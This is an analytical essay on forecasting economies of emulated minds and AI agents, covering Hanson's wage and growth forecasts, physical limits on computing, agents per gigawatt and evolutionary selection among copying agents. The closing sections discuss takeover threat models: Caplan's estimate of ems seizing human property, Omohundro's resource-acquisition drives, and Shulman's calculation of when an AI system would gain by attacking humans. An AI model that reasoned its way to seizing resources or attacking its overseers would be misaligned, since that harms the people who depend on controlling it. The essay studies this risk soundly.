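Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this to relative wages. According to an extract on Econlib, the wage premium for being smarter or healthier than other workers should mostly vanish, because employers could have as many copies of the best lawyer as they wanted. They would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today. Hanson's prediction requires that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other".

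Even if both conditions hold, "near subsistence" is an imprecise forecast. In a review, Bayesian Investor asks whether em wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50, since ems could restrain competition a little. The difference would determine how much free time an em could afford.

### Growth that speeds up every few thousand years

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson also forecast how fast such an economy would grow. He estimated that the population of hunters and gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, and that farming communities doubled about every 900 years. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and about another 60-fold with industry. If another change followed the same pattern, he wrote, the economy would soon double in a week to a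 month.

Those figures do not quite produce that range. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is about three months. The range fits better if output doubles about every six years once the change to industry is complete, as Hanson (1998) had estimated in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.

In that paper Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One adds up four exponential curves, and the other combines three and lets the change from one to the next be sudden or gradual. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters, and their average errors are almost the same, at 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of those in the past. Under that assumption, the three-curve model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the four-curve model gives 18 days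 to four years.

He also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred three-curve model predicted 22-fold. This is a fair test of forecasting within the industrial era, which was well under way by 1900, but it does not show that either model could have predicted a new era before it began.

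The growth forecast is a much weaker inference than the wage forecast. It rests on two past changes in the growth rate, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, as Hanson did. The output figures for early periods are mostly population estimates converted into output. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a participant who had built such a model himself thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate. Above all, a ratio between past growth rates does not explain what would make the next rate higher. If the wage forecast fails, one can look for the condition that failed, such as competition, but the growth forecast has no such conditions.

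The idea that each era has its own steady percentage growth rate is in doubt. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. Total factor productivity is how much an economy makes from given amounts of labour and capital. Output also depends on population and capital, so this finding does not refute Hanson's curves, but it makes extending them less safe.

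Hanson also offered a mechanism for faster growth, separate from the historical ratios. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that a single technology would rarely speed up the whole economy, because whatever it left unimproved would become a bottleneck. Even free electricity would change little, since most of its price pays for delivery. By 2008 he thought machines that could replace human labour might be the exception, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Factories could make these machines quickly, they would get cheaper as computers did, and using more computers would make computers improve faster. These are good reasons to expect faster growth, but they do not imply a doubling time of a week or a month.

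Hanson was also less sure than the 2008 article made him sound. In its opening he "expects" a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he explained on his blog that in his last draft he had written only that there "may" be one as dramatic as those two.

### Rational buyers and the shape of demand

The worked example assumed an elasticity of −1. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the rationality of buyers implies much less about total demand than economists had hoped. Even if every consumer has consistent preferences and always picks the best combination of goods they can afford, total demand is certain to have only a few weak properties. It changes without jumps as prices change, it stays the same if all prices double together, and the value of everything people want to buy equals the value of what they have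 to sell. Almost any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some group of perfectly rational consumers.

But people's incomes depend on prices. When the price of rice rises, rice farmers become richer and may eat more rice. If there are enough of them, total demand can rise with the price. This could not happen with Becker's random shoppers, because each had a fixed £60 to spend.

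In an em economy the wage is both a price and most people's income, so making buyers more rational does not make total demand easier to predict. A forecaster must measure how demand responds, and measurements on today's buyers may not apply to ems. The theorem matters less for predicting the final wage. Whatever the shape of demand, a wage above the $1 running cost gives someone a reason to make another copy, so the wage can settle only at that cost. But the running cost is also a price, and it could rise if the copies all needed the same electricity and chips.

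### Agents who read the forecast

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way governments used statistical models to choose policies. The models described patterns in past behaviour, but that behaviour depended on what people expected the government to do, so a change of policy would change their expectations and therefore the patterns. The standard example is inflation. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, and it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. But once workers expected the higher inflation, they asked for higher pay to match, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

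A published forecast can change expectations in the same way. Suppose a firm could spend $5 million training an em for the $50 trade, then run 1,000 copies for 160 hours a month each. If the wage falls as in the example, a firm that starts at once earns about $10 million over its running costs before the wage reaches $1. A firm that starts two months later earns about $2 million, which doesn't cover the training. A firm that believes the forecast will hurry or stay out. If most stay out, the copies multiply more slowly than forecast and the wage takes longer to fall, but if most hurry, it falls sooner.

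Hanson's forecast that the wage ends at $1 is more robust because he based it on the incentive to make copies, not on a pattern in past behaviour. Anyone who already has a trained copy still gains by making another while the wage is above the running cost. But if the forecast persuades workers or governments to restrict copying, it will also be wrong.

In 1994 Hanson advised his readers to spread their savings over shares and real estate, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. If millions of people followed this advice, the price investors would pay for future wages might collapse long before the first em existed.

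Paul Samuelson's 1965 paper *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* showed why changes in prices that reflect traders' forecasts are unpredictable. It concerns futures, which are contracts to buy something at a later date for a price agreed now. Suppose wheat will cost $8 after a drought and $4 otherwise, and each is equally likely. A well-informed trader will pay $6 today for wheat at harvest. Tomorrow's weather report will put the chance of drought at either 75 or 25 per cent, with equal probability, so tomorrow's price will be either $7 or $5. These average $6, so nobody can expect to profit from guessing which it will be. Any change that traders could foresee would already be in today's price (apart from a normal return for waiting and taking risks).

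Shares in a firm that owned many lawyer ems would therefore fall on the day traders came to believe Hanson's forecast. The hourly wage could still fall predictably for months, because nobody can store an hour of legal work. Fresh strawberries become cheaper every summer for the same reason. A human forecasting a world with superhuman traders should expect to do worst at predicting changes in the prices of shares and other assets, because cleverer traders leave fewer patterns in those prices.

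### Caplan's objections and Hanson's answers

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's friend and colleague, published ten objections to the book on Econlib (2016). He called the growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson had chosen a doubling time of one month, although he admitted that the historical ratios were "only a weak clue". His other evidence was a 3D printer that could make half its own parts in about three days. It could copy itself in a week if it made the rest as fast, or in five weeks if the rest took ten times as long. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, slow real growth, and that humans would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

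Caplan has the stronger argument here. A single part that the printer cannot make and that takes two years to obtain would stretch its doubling time to two years. But he is too confident in the other direction. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* points out that growth has sped up greatly over history, and argues that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another increase.

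Caplan also objected to the book's frequent argument that ems will do something because humans usually do it. Employers would copy only a few hand-picked people, and Caplan expected these to be "robot-like" workaholics with hardly any private life. He therefore thought most of the book's details were roughly the opposite of the truth. In 2008 Hanson had similarly imagined trillions of copies of a few very docile minds. If Caplan is right, Hanson's account of em habits is unreliable, but his wage forecast is more likely to hold, since docile workers would accept even lower pay.

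Another objection, from Caplan, was that Hanson's own assumptions implied a danger to humans. Hanson hoped that people who owned shares and land would live on them as retirees do now, because ems would depend on the same laws and finances. In the 1994 essay he had compared a revolt by uploads to short people deciding to kill the tall. Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he reckoned, the chance would be about 40 per cent in a single human year, which corresponds to about a hundred generations. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.5 per cent is invented, and 0.05 per cent would give about 5 per cent a year. The calculation also treats the generations as independent, although institutions that had lasted for fifty generations might be more stable than new ones. Caplan himself did not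 think the danger was real, because he expected ems to be docile.

In the comments, one reader asked Hanson what poor ems would produce in ever larger quantities. He replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist, which for ems means things like computers, energy and cooling. Another reader asked why anyone would keep an em running after it had finished a task, and Hanson pointed out that in many jobs workers learn over time about their customers and tools. A third suggested removing the ems' self-awareness so that nobody would need to motivate or fear them. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed while the rest keeps working.

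Caplan and Hanson disagreed less about wages. After a conversation that Caplan described on Econlib, they agreed that machines that were cheap and could replace people almost perfectly would push both human and robot wages down to subsistence. Humans could still consume much more than that from what they owned.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Economists have recently reached similar results without assuming brain scans. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computers can do every kind of work if given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A worker is then worth as much as the computing power needed to replace them. If a chip needs two hours to do what a bookkeeper does in one, and each hour on the chip could otherwise produce goods worth $3, no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than $6 an hour, however rich the economy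 becomes.

Restrepo distinguished bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance. Growth would stall without bottleneck work, and computers eventually do at least part of every kind of it. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves, with wages below the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

In the model, labour's share of income cannot exceed the human share of all computing power, where each worker's skills count as the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo put the capacity of all computers today at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. He also cited an estimate that computers could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the long run. Human work would then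 earn a negligible share of total income.

A shrinking share does not have to mean lower pay. Restrepo proved that total wages would be at least as high as before, although particular workers could lose. Workers could always leave as a group, produce things without AI and earn what they used to, so the rest of the economy must pay them at least that much. Hanson expected wages far below what a human needs to live on. The forecasts differ mainly in what they treat as scarce. Restrepo's proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. He accepts that it fails if the workers who left also needed land or energy, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Hanson's ems pay rents for city space that most humans could not afford.

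Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about the scarcity of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. If AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they use, each one adds less to output, and human wages fall sharply. Under a standard textbook formula in which capital earns a third of income, the wage falls by 78 per cent if the number of workers grows 1,000-fold while equipment grows tenfold. If equipment grows as fast as the number of workers, the wage does not change.

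Restrepo forecasts slower growth than Hanson does. In his model output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if computers also do research. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, for example, output might grow by 30 per cent. He expects no explosion in output unless computing power explodes. But he assumes the growth of computing power, whereas Hanson's ems build the factories that make more computers, so an important part of the disagreement is about something Restrepo did not set out to explain.

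Restrepo also showed why the timing is hard to forecast. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If firms instead lack the right program, it may arrive when computers are already plentiful, and pay in the affected trade then drops at once. A forecaster who knows where wages will end up still has to find out whether computing power or the program is holding automation back.

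### Limits on copying, cartels and single owners

All these forecasts assume that nobody restricts the number of copies. The table shows how much this matters in the $50 trade, where employers spend $50,000 an hour in total and each copy costs $1 an hour to run.

| Who decides the number of copies | Copies | Wage | Total profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing owners | 50,000 | $1 | $0 |
| A law that allows 5,000 | 5,000 | $10 | $45,000 |
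| A single owner who keeps the number at 1,000 | 1,000 | $50 | $49,000 |

A legal limit is hard for one country to maintain alone. Hanson told io9 that places with high minimum wages would lose business to places without them. He also said that firms would evade the law with hidden copies, so governments might need draconian enforcement. In 1994 he thought that even a world government might miss some covert copying.

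A single owner has a strong incentive to limit the number of copies, and could charge more than $50 if people had lost the skill to do the job themselves. Several owners could try to agree to do the same, but each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose ten owners run 100 copies each and one secretly adds another 100. The wage falls to about $45, and the cheat's profit rises from $4,900 an hour to about $8,900, while the others lose a little. Ordinary cartels often break up for this reason.

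Copies may be better at keeping agreements to hold wages up. In Hanson's lawyer example, wages fall only if so many uploads are willing to be copied that they cannot, he wrote in a footnote, "effectively conspire to keep their wages high". In the same essay he suggested that families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make to control prices. He later told io9 that these clans might become the strongest unit of organization in a society of uploads, because uploads could trust their own copies more than anyone else. Cheap copying could then produce many workers but very few independent competitors. If one clan owned all the copies in a trade, a forecaster who knew the cost of running a copy would know only the lowest price the clan could charge without losing money.

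## Energy and computing limits on any mind

A clan that owned every copy of a lawyer could charge whatever clients would pay, but it would still need electricity for the computers that run the copies. Like any budget constraint, this need for energy limits a single agent as much as a million. It sets a maximum on what agents can do without determining how much they will do. For example, a car with 50 litres of fuel that gets at most 15 kilometres per litre can travel at most 750 kilometres.

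To forecast the actual distance, we would need to know something about the driver, such as that she drives a taxi and it is Saturday night. For superhuman agents, the equivalent would be knowing that they compete hard, or that they want something for which more computation is always useful.

### What it costs to erase a bit

When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, it loses the record of what the cell held before. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this loss requires a minimum amount of energy.

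A box containing a single gas molecule shows why resetting a bit takes energy. The box represents 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To reset the box to 0 without looking inside, we push a piston in from the right as far as the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. The average pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives kT × ln 2, or about 0.69kT. The walls keep the molecule at room temperature, so its energy stays the same and all the work leaves the box as heat.

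Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One gigawatt, the output of a large power station, is a billion joules a second, which is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second.

Landauer's limit on the heat released by erasing a bit applies to every device, not just to a piston. Seth Lloyd (2000) gives the general argument in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. An erased memory cell ends up in the same state whatever it held, so the difference must remain somewhere else. If nobody keeps a copy, it ends up in the motion of nearby molecules, as heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured this heat using a microscopic bead that a laser held on one of two sides of a trap. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer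 the heat came to Landauer's limit.

Refrigerating a computer does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase information. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundred times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room at 300 kelvin, so the total is the same. The minimum is lower only if the computer can release its heat somewhere cold, such as deep space.

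### An agent that tracks every molecule

Maxwell's demon, which could spoil a physicist's forecast by sorting fast molecules from slow ones, seems to escape these limits. The sorting would split lukewarm gas into a hot part and a cold part, and an engine could run on the temperature difference, so the demon would get useful energy from knowledge alone.

In the one-molecule box, again the easiest case, the demon looks to see which half the molecule is in, slides a partition into the middle, and lets the molecule push the partition outward. The push yields at most kT × ln 2 of work. The demon's memory now holds one bit, "left" or "right". To keep repeating this with a memory of fixed size, the demon has to clear that bit, which takes at least kT × ln 2 of work, so it gains no net work.

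This answer comes from the physicist Charles Bennett. *The No Cloning Theorem versus the Second Law of Thermodynamics* summarizes his 1982 argument that the demon can look at the molecule without any unavoidable waste, but cannot erase the record without it. Léon Brillouin had earlier argued that the unavoidable waste comes from looking, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) takes that side again. The two sides disagree about which step causes the waste, but they agree that the demon cannot achieve a net gain in usable energy.

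One bit of information about each of the 10²² molecules in the half-litre bottle can yield at most 29 joules of work, enough to lift a three-kilogram weight by a metre. Clearing those bits from memory takes at least 29 joules too. Even a superhuman agent that knew exactly where every molecule was would have to use energy to clear its memory.

### Computing without forgetting

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do a lot without erasing any. According to Lloyd, John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off kT × ln 2 of heat, but he was wrong. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who has the output can recover the input, and in principle the operation need not waste any energy. An AND operation gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0,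 so the operation erases information.

In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. One such step, the Toffoli gate, passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. When the calculation is done, the machine can copy out its answer and run the steps backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

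Computing without erasing intermediate results takes roughly twice as many steps, plus extra memory to hold those results. An agent still has to erase some information. It must discard the record of each error it corrects, and if it keeps observing the world, it must either delete old observations or keep adding memory. The 3.5 × 10²⁹ figure limits only erasure, so it does not by itself determine how much computing a gigawatt could support.

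Lloyd found a limit on computing speed that also applies to reversible machines. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a reliably distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Here E is the energy the computer contains, whereas Landauer's bound applies to the energy it uses up.

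Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change their maximum total computing speed. Each of N processors gets E/N and runs N times more slowly, so one mind using a kilogram of matter has the same limit as a million minds using a milligram each. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the bound to all physical systems, so an agent could not escape it by building itself from something other than silicon.

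Lloyd cautioned that computers may never reach these limits. Ordinary laptops fall far short because nearly all their energy is tied up in the mass of their atoms and they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

### Nielsen's limits on a dominant AI

Michael Nielsen's 1998 reply to Vinge relied on limits like these. He thought that even if an AI dominated every area of human life and could do anything physics allows, forecasters would have plenty to work on, because nobody yet knows where all the limits are. Special relativity made faster-than-light signals look impossible, since they would allow messages to the past. Physicists can also find new limits in old theories. In 1982 two groups of researchers found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

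He added a limit from the theory of computation, using a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to find the output of a circuit, which is a network of simple operations such as AND and NOT. This is easy for a computer that has the whole circuit, because it can work through it step by step. In the succinct version, the circuit is too big to write out, and the computer gets only a short rule for looking up how any given operation connects to the others. If the rule identifies each operation by a 200-bit number, there can be 2²⁰⁰ operations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Lloyd's ultimate kilogram would need about 94 years to work through that circuit one operation at a time. With 300-bit numbers, it would need about 10³² years.

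Many circuits have shortcuts, but computer scientists have proved that no method is fast for all of them. Most specialists expect this to hold for quantum computers too, but nobody has proved it, so Nielsen overstated the result when he wrote that the proof covers them.

He called the constraints he had listed "arguably not so interesting". They do not settle his doubts about forecasting institutions, because a proof about circuits holds equally in a world of competing firms, a world empire and a world where nobody builds the computer.

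### How many agents a gigawatt can run

Electricity and chips set much lower limits than physics does. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The first report projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

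To turn power into a number of agents, we can borrow most of the steps from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). The unit is an agent that gets through as much work in a day as a person does in eight hours, on tasks that current models can do at all. The calculation for one gigawatt makes five assumptions:

1. All the power goes to running agents. In practice developers also train new models, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses only about 44 per cent of its chips to run existing ones.
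2. The chips are Nvidia H100s, which Epoch AI uses as its standard unit. AI chips of that generation draw 700 watts, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Within a decade, it's conceivable that 60-80% of all jobs could be lost*. Doubling this to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives 1,400 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 714,000 chips. Newer chips do more per watt.
3. Each chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the figure), but models keep it only 5 to 30 per cent busy.
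4. A model of GPT-5's size needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces.
5. A day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. Epoch AI took this from software tasks set by METR, an organization that tests AI models, on which GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for what takes a person an hour.

| | Fewest agents | Middle | Most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
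| Share of the chips' rated speed in use | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| Operations per token | 600 billion | 300 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per day's work | 8 million | 2.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Agents per gigawatt | 1.3 million | 20 million | 460 million |

In the middle case, each agent uses about 50 watts and each token about 1.8 joules. This fits reasonably well with the 0.3 watt-hours that Ritchie gives for a typical text query in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, which would be enough for an answer of about 600 tokens. Epoch AI's median for OpenAI, 7 million workers on 480,000 chips, comes to about 10 million workers per gigawatt with the same allowance for power.

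The last assumption is the weakest. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* identifies tokens per unit of useful work as the little-measured quantity on which such estimates depend. Epoch AI also tried counting tokens at the speed of human thought, about 240,000 in a working day, which would let the same gigawatt run ten times as many agents. Dividing the computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives only about 170,000 agents. For the same power supply, the count varies a thousandfold with the definition of an agent. It may mean little for a superhuman agent, whose day's work has no human equivalent.

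An estimate can also start from spending. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods is to calculate how many such workers could be hired with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI services. Because this method measures demand, it is closer to an estimate of current use than of the maximum possible.

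At the middle estimate, the 17 gigawatts of purpose-built AI data centres that the IEA had tracked by September 2026 would run over 300 million agents. All the world's electricity would run about 65 billion, or eight for every living person, if enough chips existed.

A new power station adds no computing capacity without the equipment to deliver and use its electricity. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and chip packaging as bottlenecks, on a timescale of up to six years. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. American developers had plans in August 2026 for about 180 gigawatts of gas plant to supply data centres, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), but turbines are arriving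 late. In April the IEA had expected on-site gas to supply data centres with only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

These queues help to explain why total electricity use has been easier to forecast than its parts. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses, such as agents that work through many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Yet data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, in line with the agency's projection, though one year is a short record. If a task needs a tenth of the energy next year, the power forecast will not have changed, but the same gigawatt will run 200 million agents instead of 20 million.

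### Whether the ceiling is too high to matter

At its full rated speed, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, including its share of cooling. That is 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Even if each operation had to erase a few hundred bits, the chip would still use about a million times the minimum. Lloyd's limit would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform 10³⁵ times as many operations a second as the chip. Limits this far from current hardware rule out almost nothing that a planner for the 2030s would worry about.

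The faster an economy grows, the sooner physical limits constrain it. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply. If electricity use doubled every 25 years, it would reach that level in about four centuries. In Hanson's forecast the economy doubles in about a month, and if its electricity use kept pace, it would need all that sunlight within sixteen months. So whatever the ems want, their economy would have to get much more out of each joule, expand beyond the Earth, or grow more slowly.

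The tighter ceilings are also the ones an agent can do the most to raise. No one can get a new electrical transformer overnight, but over several years a clever agent could design better chips, write programs that need fewer operations, or take over electricity that now goes to other uses. In the middle estimate, the electricity for an hour of an agent's work costs under two cents at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that an hour-long debugging task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a human engineer. Agents that earned anything like that could outbid most other users of electricity, so the present share of 1.7 per cent is a poor guide to how much they might eventually use.

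Known physics may be incomplete, and this has led to wrong forecasts before. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, added up the sources of energy he knew of and concluded that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. The Sun is more than 4 billion years old. His estimate was too low because it left out nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet. New physics can add limits as well as remove them. Relativity set a maximum speed for signals and showed that a kilogram of coal contains about three billion times the energy that burning it releases.

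This is a good reason not to treat Lloyd's number as final, but a weaker reason to ignore energy budgets over a decade or two. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first nuclear power station to feed a grid opened in 1954. A superhuman agent might get from discovery to power station much faster, but it would have to start with the existing power stations.

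## Selection among agents that copy themselves

If a power station can support only 20 million agents, an owner who wants to run one more has to shut another down. An outsider who cannot predict what any of these agents will decide may still be able to predict which kinds will be common in five years, because kinds that earn their running costs and multiply will take over the chips, whatever they intend. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms in 1950.

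### Firms that survive without calculating

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the assumption, usual among economists at the time, that a firm picks whatever action brings the largest profit. He argued that this rule is meaningless for a firm that cannot see the future. A baker deciding whether to open a second shop faces a range of possible profits either way, and the two ranges overlap. He may prefer one range, but neither is "the maximum". *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of the paper's origins, traces this concern with uncertainty to Alchian's work on military systems at the RAND Corporation.

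Alchian looked instead at which firms survive. Firms that lose money close, leaving the profitable ones. A firm can survive without finding the best possible plan, because it only has to do better than its actual competitors, and it may do that by luck.

He showed how much an economist can predict from this alone by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, because the cars on other roads will run out of petrol. If someone moves the petrol to another road, traffic will reappear there, although no traveller has changed course.

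Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every laundry owner says in a survey that he will not change his staffing. Sixty laundries employ four people per machine and forty employ two, an average of 3.2. If the higher wages force half of the four-person laundries to close, the average falls to about 2.9. An economist who predicted that laundries would employ fewer people per machine would be right, even though every owner answered truthfully. He added in a footnote that physicists do not assume that atoms know physics either, and that the similarity to Gibbs's statistical mechanics was "not mere coincidence".

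Survival is poor evidence of skill, however. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as its two players are tied again. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen, if the players leave the game to their heirs. Because a million pairs started, chance alone explains the last dozen, though someone who met only those pairs might credit them with some special ability.

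Which types become common also depends on which types somebody tries. Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of firm appears from the chance that it survives once it appears, and his method predicts only the second. As with Jaynes's list of states, a forecaster who leaves out a possible type cannot predict whether it will survive.

Another difficulty, raised by the economist Sidney Winter, is that Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity without explaining how a successful way of working stays the same from year to year, or how rivals copy it. If a firm does well by accident, neither the firm nor its rivals may know what to repeat.

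### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American who had taken up population genetics in London, published an equation that keeps survival and copying apart. It gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v × d)

- z is one agent's value of the trait, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average.
- v is relative fitness. It is the number of copies an agent leaves (including itself, if it survives) divided by the average number.
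- Cov(v, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of v × z minus the average of v times the average of z. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- d is the difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. E(v × d) averages these differences, giving more weight to agents that leave more copies.

Take four agents that differ in how much of their income they spend on copying themselves.

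| Agent | Share of income spent on copying, z | Copies next month | Relative fitness, v | v × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 30% | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Average | 25% | 2 | 1 | 31.25 |

The covariance is 31.25 − 1 × 25, or 6.25. If all the copies are exact, the second term is zero and the average rises from 25 to 31.25 per cent. Averaging the next month's eight agents directly gives the same result. If the owners adjust every copy to spend two points less than its original, the second term is −2 and the average rises by only 4.25 points. If they cut it by 6.25 points, the average does not change, even though agent D still leaves the most copies.

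The Price equation is true by definition, for laundries as well as for bacteria, so no observation could refute it. To make a forecast with it, a forecaster has to add a claim about the world, usually that the covariance between a trait and the number of copies will stay roughly the same.

The forecast is simple when there are only two types. If one type makes up 1 per cent of a population and grows 10 per cent a month faster than the other, the ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and increases by a factor of 1.1 each month. The two types are equal in number after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48, months.

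| Month | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the faster type | 1% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 23.8% | 49.5% | 75.5% | 90.6% |

The faster type's share grows by about 0.1 percentage points in the first month and by 2.4 points a month when it makes up half the population. Near the end the gains shrink again, because few slower agents are left to displace. The result doesn't depend on why the type grows faster, but it depends heavily on how much faster it grows and for how long. With an advantage of 1 per cent a month, the type takes more than 38 years to reach half the population. If the advantage is 10 per cent a month but disappears after a year, its share stops growing at about 3 per cent.

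### What Bostrom, Shulman and Hendrycks expected

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to future minds. In one of his scenarios, agents that spend everything they earn on whatever helps them multiply crowd out agents that spend part of it on things humans value for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship. The world fills with efficient workers who never enjoy anything. In another, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialized programs until nobody conscious is left. Such a civilization could keep growing and inventing. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a worldwide policy that changed which types multiply could prevent this.

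The direction of Bostrom's forecast is easier to defend than any date for it. Suppose agents that reinvest all their income grow by 10 per cent a month, and agents that spend a tenth of it on music grow by 9 per cent. If the agents that buy music start as half the population, they take about 42 years to shrink to 1 per cent. If the reinvesting agents doubled every month and the others grew by 90 per cent, the same decline would take about seven and a half years.

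Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this need not lead to conflict with humans if the system might lose. The system has to compare the expected value of cooperating with that of an attack that may fail. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the system, losing is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 0.3. It then has reason to attack only if its chance of winning is above 30 per cent. If humans can easily give it nearly everything it wants, so that cooperating is worth 0.95, its chance of winning must be above 95 per cent. Shulman therefore suggested building systems with modest wants and making credible commitments that narrow the gap in value between cooperating and winning.

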